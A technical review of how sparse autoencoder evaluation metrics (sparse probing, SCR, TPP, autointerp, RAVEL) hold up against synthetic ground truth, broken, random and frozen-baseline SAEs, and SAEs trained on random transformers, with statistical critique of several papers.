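To see whether the correlations depend on the details of the planted data, Chanin repeated the test on three altered generators. One halves the firing rates, one multiplies them by 1.5, and one makes the strengths of the features vary 2.5 times as much. For each, he trained five new SAEs at different L0 levels and used a single task seed. These are the correlations with GT-MCC among the trained SAEs:

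| Score | Standard, 35 SAEs | More varied strengths, 5 SAEs | Firing rates halved, 5 SAEs | Firing rates × 1.5, 5 SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one common feature, k = 16 | +0.49 | +0.90 | 0.00 | +1.00 |
| TPP, rare groups, top-10 | +0.42 | +0.90 | +0.60 | +1.00 |
| SCR, top-10 | +0.65 | +0.90 | +0.30 | −0.10 |

The range of ρ for SCR, from +0.90 to −0.10, is compatible with a fragile metric, but also with a moderately good one tested on very small panels. Chanin makes this range one of his main arguments against SCR and writes that it goes far beyond what noise in sampling tasks could explain, though he says in his limitations section that it includes noise from using one task seed. With five SAEs, swapping two neighbours in the ranking is enough to lower ρ from +1.00 to +0.90. Suppose the true correlation were +0.65 on every generator. By a rough calculation that assumes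 normally distributed scores, a panel of five SAEs would still give −0.10 or lower about one time in ten, and at least one of three such panels would do so about one time in four.

Sparse probing has a bad result too, a correlation of zero with GT-MCC when firing rates are halved. Chanin attributes this to GT-MCC rising with L0 over part of the range on that generator and falling over the rest, not to a failure of calibration. But a metric that tracked GT-MCC would rise and fall with it, so the zero suggests that probing accuracy was following something else, possibly L0 itself. If five SAEs are too few to count this result against sparse probing, they are also too few to count −0.10 against SCR.

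Chanin reports that, for common groups at top-10, TPP correlates more strongly with planted quality on the three altered generators (+0.75, +0.65 and +0.77) than on the standard one (+0.18). These figures include his four control SAEs (three broken and one perfect), which are easy to rank, so they are not comparable with the −0.03 for trained SAEs alone. Still, TPP's lack of correlation at top-10 may be partly specific to the standard generator.

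The result of the negative control for sparse probing also changes with the generator. With the controls included, the correlation on single rare features rises from +0.23 on the standard generator to +0.73 with higher firing rates and +0.67 with more varied strengths. Chanin's explanation is that when rare features fire more often, they become detectable through the latents of common features that fire with them. This could explain the first increase but not the second, because varying the strengths does not make the features fire more often.

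### The probe's batch size

SCR trains its probes on small batches of activations, and the batch size affects the result. With the number of passes through the data fixed, a batch size of 64 gives a quarter as many weight updates as 16, so the biased probe may end up relying on S to a different degree. Chanin varied only this setting and measured the correlation between SCR top-10 and GT-MCC:

| Batch size | Correlation |
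|---|---|
| 8 | +0.72 |
| 16 (default) | +0.79 |
| 32 | +0.70 |
| 64 | +0.54 |

The +0.79 correlation is higher than the +0.65 reported earlier because this test includes the four controls and uses only one task seed, with nine SCR tasks. For the same 39 SAEs, the average over all three task seeds is +0.64, so the other two seeds must average about +0.57. Drawing new tasks therefore changed the correlation almost as much as raising the batch size from 16 to 64.

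All four batch sizes were tested on the same nine tasks, so the drop at 64 is probably real for those tasks. It is much less certain whether 16 is better than 8 or 32 in general. Chanin notes that batch size also matters for TPP's probes but gives no comparable figures. A paper that reports either metric should state the batch size, because changing it to speed up the evaluation could also change which SAE scores highest.

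### Independent checks

Chanin is the audit's only author and a co-author of both SAEBench and *SynthSAEBench*. He has little obvious reason to be hard on SAEBench, which makes his criticism of it more credible. His role in designing the synthetic data is a concern, however, because he chose the planted features, the measures of quality, the tasks and the rule for passing. So far, no one appears to have independently replicated the correlations, and the other developers of SAEBench do not appear to have published a reply.

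Chanin has published his code, and repeating the test would take fairly little compute. He estimates less than 20 hours on an H100 graphics card to train the 35 SAEs and about 60 hours for all the synthetic evaluations.

Another check could use the simpler planted data that Korznikov and colleagues generated. When every feature was equally common, their TopK SAE recovered nearly all the features, while the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none. If sparse probing tracks quality, the TopK SAE should score far above the other three on it.

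## Broken, random and perfect autoencoders as controls

Some SAEs are known to be good or bad because of how they were made, so they can be used to test a metric. A sound metric should give a low score to an SAE that a researcher has broken on purpose and its highest score to one built from the true features. These controls can't show whether a metric can distinguish between two good SAEs, but a metric that scores the controls wrongly is clearly faulty. Broken SAEs can also serve as controls on real language models, where nobody knows the true features.

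### What each control removes

Chanin broke SAEs in two main ways. One was to shuffle the decoder, randomly giving each latent another latent's direction. The encoder stays the same, so every latent fires on the same tokens as before and just as strongly. The decoder also contains the same set of directions, but they no longer match the latents. A latent that fires on French text might now add the direction for baseball.

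Chanin's other control replaced the encoder and decoder with random weights and used a firing threshold that kept L0 about the same. For the Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents, the random version has an L0 of 124.5 and the original 124.7. But this matches only the average firing rate. The original has a learned threshold for each latent, ranging from 2.59 to 16.76, while Chanin gave all the random latents the same one, so some may fire on most tokens and others almost never. A stricter control would also match how often each latent fires.

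The synthetic-data experiments also included a random SAE without the matched L0 and an oracle autoencoder. The oracle's decoder contains the 4,096 most common planted directions, and its encoder returns their exact strengths, so its GT-MCC and GT-F1 are both 1.

### Scores of the broken SAEs

Chanin scored the Gemma Scope SAE and its two broken versions three times each, with new evaluation seeds. To save compute, he used fewer datasets for sparse probing and SCR, and 200 latents instead of 1,000 for autointerp, so the scores can be compared with each other but not with his earlier ones.

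| Metric | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random, same L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 ± 0.004 | 0.857 ± 0.005 | 0.744 ± 0.008 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.881 ± 0.000 | 0.881 ± 0.000 | 0.745 ± 0.003 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 ± 0.010 | 0.790 ± 0.005 | 0.694 ± 0.012 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.208 ± 0.025 | −0.002 ± 0.039 | −0.002 ± 0.001 |
| TPP top-10 | 0.046 ± 0.029 | 0.004 ± 0.008 | 0.002 ± 0.004 |
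| RAVEL disentangle | 0.697 ± 0.004 | 0.290 ± 0.002 | 0.291 ± 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder doesn't change the sparse probing, sae-probes or autointerp scores, and Chanin counts these results as failures. They are limits of scope more than faults, since none of the three metrics uses the decoder. The decoder doesn't matter to a researcher who only wants to detect concepts. But it matters to someone who plans to steer a model by adding a latent's direction to its activations, and these scores would not reveal that the directions are wrong, though reconstruction error would.

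Shuffling sharply lowers the SCR and RAVEL scores, as it should. RAVEL's disentangle score falls from 0.697 to 0.290, which contradicts two of the paper's appendices. They list it as an encoder-only metric, and shuffling could not have lowered such a metric.

Chanin also counts TPP as a pass, but three scorings are too few to establish that. He does not define the ± values here. If they are standard deviations, the standard error of the difference between the original and the shuffled SAE is

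√((0.029² + 0.008²) / 3) ≈ 0.017

and t is 0.042 / 0.017 ≈ 2.4. Because the two spreads are so unequal, Welch's version of the t-test is the appropriate one. It leaves only about 2.3 degrees of freedom, so t would have to reach about 3.8. The p-value is about 0.12. If the ± values are standard errors instead, t falls to 1.4.

TPP probably responds to shuffling. When Chanin rescored the same SAE five times for his noise study, TPP top-10 averaged 0.037 with a standard deviation of 0.015. The score of 0.004 after shuffling would be significantly lower than those scores (p ≈ 0.007). He does not list TPP among the metrics he cut down for the controls, so the two sets of scores may be comparable. However, he does not list sae-probes either, and its score for this SAE is 0.881 in the controls and 0.806 in the noise study. The difference is far larger than the metric's noise, so something else must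 have changed.

A few more TPP scorings, at 20 to 40 minutes each, would settle this question and help confirm that TPP's probes take activations, not latents, as input.

### Subtracting the floor

The random SAE scores 0.744 on sparse probing, where guessing scores about 0.50. Although it has learned nothing, it beats guessing by 0.244, which is 68% of the original SAE's margin of 0.358. It scores this well because each random latent is a projection of the activation and keeps some information about the text. Among 16,384 latents, the evaluation can find five that happen to separate the classes fairly well.

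One way to correct for the floor is to ask how much of the remaining range an SAE covers:

adjusted score = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

For sparse probing, this gives (0.858 − 0.744) / (1 − 0.744) = 0.45. The adjusted scores are 0.53 for sae-probes and 0.31 for autointerp. A judge that always predicted that the latent does not fire would score 0.71, just above the 0.694 floor for autointerp, so the descriptions of random latents seem useless.

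Subtracting the random SAE's score makes SAEs look worse but increases the percentage differences between them. Suppose a new SAE scores 0.870 on sparse probing, which is 1.4% above the original's 0.858. Its lead over the random SAE is 0.126, which is 11% above the original's lead of 0.114. The gap between the two SAEs is still 0.012 and the noise is unchanged, so the subtraction can't make an unreliable difference reliable.

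Subtracting the floor, which is the score of a comparable random SAE, can change a ranking if the floors differ. As an invented example, suppose a wider SAE scores 0.865 but a random SAE of the same width scores 0.760, because the evaluation has more random latents to choose from. The wider SAE scores higher than the original, but it beats its floor by 0.105, while the original beats its floor by 0.114. Chanin measured the floor for only one SAE, so a researcher who compares different widths or sparsity levels would need to measure more floors.

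For RAVEL, a broken SAE is probably the wrong baseline. An edit that changed nothing would have a cause score near 0 and an isolation score near 1, so its disentangle score would be about 0.5. Both broken SAEs score only 0.29, presumably because RAVEL does not add back the reconstruction error, so they disrupt the model's other answers too. The original SAE scores 0.41 above the broken SAEs, but only 0.20 above an edit that changes nothing.

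### Why a perfect SAE can lose

At top-10, SCR ranks the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin treats this as one of SCR's most serious faults but does not explain why it happens. It is possibly because SCR sets latents to zero without adjusting the classifier's threshold.

Suppose a biased probe should detect the target feature T but also relies on the unwanted feature S. It answers yes if 0.8T + 1.2S is greater than 1, where T and S are 1 when the feature fires and 0 otherwise. In the training data, T and S are always both on or both off, so the probe makes no mistakes. The balanced test set has all four combinations:

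| Input | Nothing deleted | Half of S deleted | All of S deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| T and S | 2.0, correct | 1.4, correct | 0.8, wrong |
| T only | 0.8, wrong | 0.8, wrong | 0.8, wrong |
| S only | 1.2, wrong | 0.6, correct | 0, correct |
| Neither | 0, correct | 0, correct | 0, correct |
| Accuracy | 50% | 75% | 50% |

If the unbiased reference probe is 100% accurate, an SAE that deletes half of S gets an SCR score of 0.5, while a perfect SAE that deletes all of S gets 0. The perfect SAE scores lower because the threshold of 1 suited activations in which S supplied part of the total, and T alone cannot reach it.

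Replacing S with its average contribution, 0.6, would avoid this. The total would then be 1.4 whenever T is on and 0.6 whenever T is off, so the probe would always be right. Rerunning SCR on the oracle with averages instead of zeros would show whether zeroing explains the oracle's low rank.

The fixed number of deletions could also hurt the oracle, because eight or nine of the 10 remove features unrelated to S. It probably hurts good SAEs at top-500 in the same way. The biased probe may also rely on features that tend to fire with S, such as its parent or children in the planted hierarchy. A trained SAE that mixes these features into a few latents could remove more of the bias with 10 deletions than an SAE that represents each feature separately.

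Chanin reports the oracle's rank but not how far the 11 SAEs above it are ahead, and SCR has few synthetic tasks, so some of them may be ahead by chance. SCR still ranks most of the trained SAEs below the oracle, so it can probably separate poor SAEs from decent ones at this setting. But a researcher who keeps optimizing for the score may eventually move an SAE away from the true features.

### How controls change a correlation

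Controls are easy to rank, so adding them to a panel can make a metric look more useful than it is. Suppose four trained SAEs rank 1, 2, 3 and 4 in quality but 2, 4, 1 and 3 on a metric. The squared rank differences sum to 10, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 60/60 = 0. If we add an oracle that ranks first on both and a random SAE that ranks last on both, the sum is still 10, but ρ rises to 1 − 60/210 = +0.71 because there are now six SAEs, even though the metric is no better at choosing between the trained ones.

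Adding the four controls to the 35 trained SAEs also raises the correlations for TPP at top-10 on common features, from −0.03 to +0.18 with GT-MCC and from −0.69 to −0.22 with GT-F1.

The controls can account for the whole increase in the GT-F1 correlation. A ρ of −0.69 for 35 SAEs means that Σd² is about 12,070. If each control has the same rank on both measures, at the top or bottom, Σd² stays the same and

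ρ = 1 − 6 × 12,070 / (39 × 1,520) = −0.22

which is exactly the value in the paper. TPP therefore seems to put the oracle at or near the top, which SCR does not.

For GT-MCC, the same calculation gives +0.26 instead of the reported +0.18. The shuffled SAE probably explains the difference. Shuffling does not lower GT-MCC, because the score does not depend on which latent each direction belongs to. Measured by GT-MCC, the shuffled SAE is as good as the original, so a metric is penalised for rightly giving it a low score.

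Chanin leaves the controls out of his main correlations. This is the better practice because a control works best as a separate check that a metric either passes or fails.

### SAEs with one random part

A fully random SAE is easy to beat. Korznikov and colleagues set a harder test by fixing one part of an SAE near random values and training the rest. Their synthetic experiment had already shown that SAEs can reconstruct well but miss most of the planted features and find almost none except the most frequent.

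On real language models, they trained three baselines:

- The Frozen Decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, while the encoder learns.
- The Frozen Encoder keeps its random encoder directions, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- The Soft-Frozen Decoder can change its directions, but each one must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE on 500 million tokens, using activations from two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. Each SAE had 32 latents per activation dimension, or 73,728 latents for Gemma. They conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing, measured with RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72).

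No single baseline achieves all of these results. The probing score comes from the Frozen Decoder and the editing score from the Soft-Frozen Decoder. These are the averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, k = 1 | Sparse probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
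| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Each baseline does clearly worse than the trained SAE on at least one metric. The Soft-Frozen Decoder comes close on reconstruction, matches the trained SAE on RAVEL and scores 0.88 on interpretability, but it scores 0.126 lower on sparse probing at k = 5. The Frozen Decoder is the best baseline at probing, but its RAVEL score falls most of the way to 0.5. Picking the best of several baselines for each metric also favours baselines that scored well by chance.

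Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 comparisons per metric and found the trained SAEs significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for sparse probing at k = 1 and 20 for RAVEL. They report that roughly a quarter of the probing and editing comparisons were not significant, but by these counts it was 19 of 60, or nearly a third.

A non-significant difference also doesn't show that two scores are equal. On RAVEL, the fully trained and Soft-Frozen SAEs have standard deviations of 0.049 and 0.038 over three seeds. The 95% interval for the difference extends about 0.10 on either side of the measured 0.008, so the trained SAE could be better by as much as about 0.09.

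The RAVEL results on the other layers add little. On layer 19 of Gemma, the trained BatchTopK SAE scores 0.512 and the baselines score between 0.491 and 0.509. On Llama, the trained SAE scores 0.533. If an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5, even the trained SAEs barely improve on it in these layers, so the small gaps between them and the baselines are not evidence that random directions are as good as learned ones.

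### How much the baselines still learn

One objection is that these baselines are far from random. In the Frozen Decoder, the whole encoder is trained, and sparse probing and autointerp depend only on the encoder, so good scores on those two metrics could mean that the encoder has found real concepts. Even the fixed directions contain some information about the model, because the version in the table draws them from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations.

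The Soft-Frozen Decoder also has more freedom than its name suggests. A similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. If the starting direction is r and the SAE wants to represent an unrelated feature u, it can learn

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

and reach a similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Among 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest one to a given feature would typically have a similarity of only about 0.1.

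Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that a given feature lies within any latent's allowed range is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The calculation is right, but it only rules out any latent starting with a similarity of 0.8 or more to the feature's direction. A latent can still become useful by turning partway towards the feature.

Their best reply is an experiment with a tighter limit, a minimum similarity of 0.95. Explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.691, but sparse probing at k = 1 fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and RAVEL from 0.728 to 0.681. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because a direction could still reach a similarity of 0.31 with an unrelated feature, and the encoder was still unconstrained.

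The paper also reports that decoder directions in an ordinary JumpReLU SAE mostly stay close to their starting points early in training. After 5% of training, the SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. This suggests the Soft-Frozen Decoder resembles a normal SAE early in training, though the paper does not report how far the directions had moved by the end.

The Frozen Encoder is the fairest control for sparse probing and autointerp because it randomises the part they measure. It does much worse on both. Only about 30% of its latents have interpretability scores above 0.7, whereas the trained SAE averages 0.90. On sparse probing at k = 5, it scores 0.731, close to the 0.744 of Chanin's fully random SAE despite the differences in setup. If 0.731 is the floor, the Frozen Decoder keeps only 56% of the trained SAE's advantage:

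(0.797 − 0.731) / (0.849 − 0.731) = 0.56

Korznikov and colleagues also consider the objection that groups of latents might represent concepts even if single latents do not. They answer that the best baselines lose only 3–8% at k = 5. But those percentages are calculated from scores that include the floor, and on layer 12 of Gemma the gap is larger at k = 5 (0.052) than at k = 1 (0.029).

Their narrower conclusion, that good scores are not enough to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features, holds up better. They describe the work as a critique of evaluation, not a verdict on SAEs. The Frozen Decoder shows that an SAE can do fairly well at probing with directions it never learned, which agrees with the shuffled-decoder result. The Soft-Frozen Decoder shows that an SAE can do well on autointerp and RAVEL even when most of each direction is random.

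Korznikov and colleagues go too far in concluding that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artefact of the synthetic setup. TopK recovered far more planted features than the other architectures, but on Gemma its frozen versions scored close to the fully trained one. If a good score on these metrics doesn't establish that an SAE has found the right features, similar scores for the frozen and trained versions don't show that TopK failed to find them.

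For new architectures, they recommend training all three baselines on the same data, scoring them on every metric used to support the architecture, and reporting the gap for each metric separately. With their setup, each baseline takes about 12 hours on an A100 graphics card, so using three training seeds would add more than 100 hours.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

A researcher can also train an ordinary SAE on a language model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version of each model had its weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, either throughout the model or everywhere except the layers that convert tokens to vectors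 and back.

A language model described a sample of 100 latents per SAE, then judged whether highlighted tokens in a text were ones on which the latent fires. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for trained and random models overlapped. Heap and colleagues also gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so a word had a different vector each time it appeared. Scores for this control were near chance, so the judge was not simply approving every description.

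Latents from random models are probably easy to describe because they are simple. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. In random models, latents tended to fire on one or a few tokens at every layer, while in trained models they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A description such as "fires on the word 'the'" can be accurate without revealing anything the model has learned, because even random weights give the same word similar activations each time, and an SAE can find that pattern.

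The overlap does not appear in every setting. Random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively low, and earlier work by Anthropic found a clear difference between random and trained one-layer transformers. Karvonen and others also found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because its concepts are naturally sparse, so a random network may pass that sparse structure on.

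Their result suggests that autointerp could wrongly rank an SAE with many single-word latents above one with more abstract latents that are harder to describe. Reporting the spread over tokens next to the autointerp score would reveal this. The result is not direct evidence that autointerp ranks SAEs badly, though, since researchers normally compare SAEs trained on the same model.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found a measure that does respond to whether the language model was trained. It uses only the SAE's decoder. When F directions share d dimensions and F is larger than d, a linear readout of one feature always picks up some of the others. The average squared size of this cross-talk can't be lower than

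W = (F − d) / (d(F − 1))

The measure is the lowest cross-talk that a particular decoder allows, divided by W. It depends on a number h for each feature, known as its leverage, which is higher when a linear readout can isolate the feature more cleanly:

R = d / (F(F − d)) × (Σ 1/hᵢ − F)

The h values always add up to d, and R is 1 when they are all equal. For three features in two dimensions, values of 2/3 each give R = (2/3) × (4.5 − 3) = 1. Values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 give R = (2/3) × (4.78 − 3) ≈ 1.19.

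Random directions had an R between 1.0000 and 1.0005, while the released SAEs ranged from 1.0055 to 1.2018. Borobia and colleagues also used one recipe to train SAEs on a model and on a randomly initialised copy of it. In all 10 layers compared, the SAEs for the random copy had an R close to 1, between 1.0038 and 1.0065. Most of the excess over 1 in the released SAEs therefore seems to come from what the language model learned rather than from SAE training.

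The two ranges overlap slightly, so a value near 1.006 could come from either a trained or a random model. R is also unsuitable for ranking SAEs, because a higher value means more cross-talk, which makes features harder to read out. Yet SAEs trained on real models have higher values than those trained on random ones.
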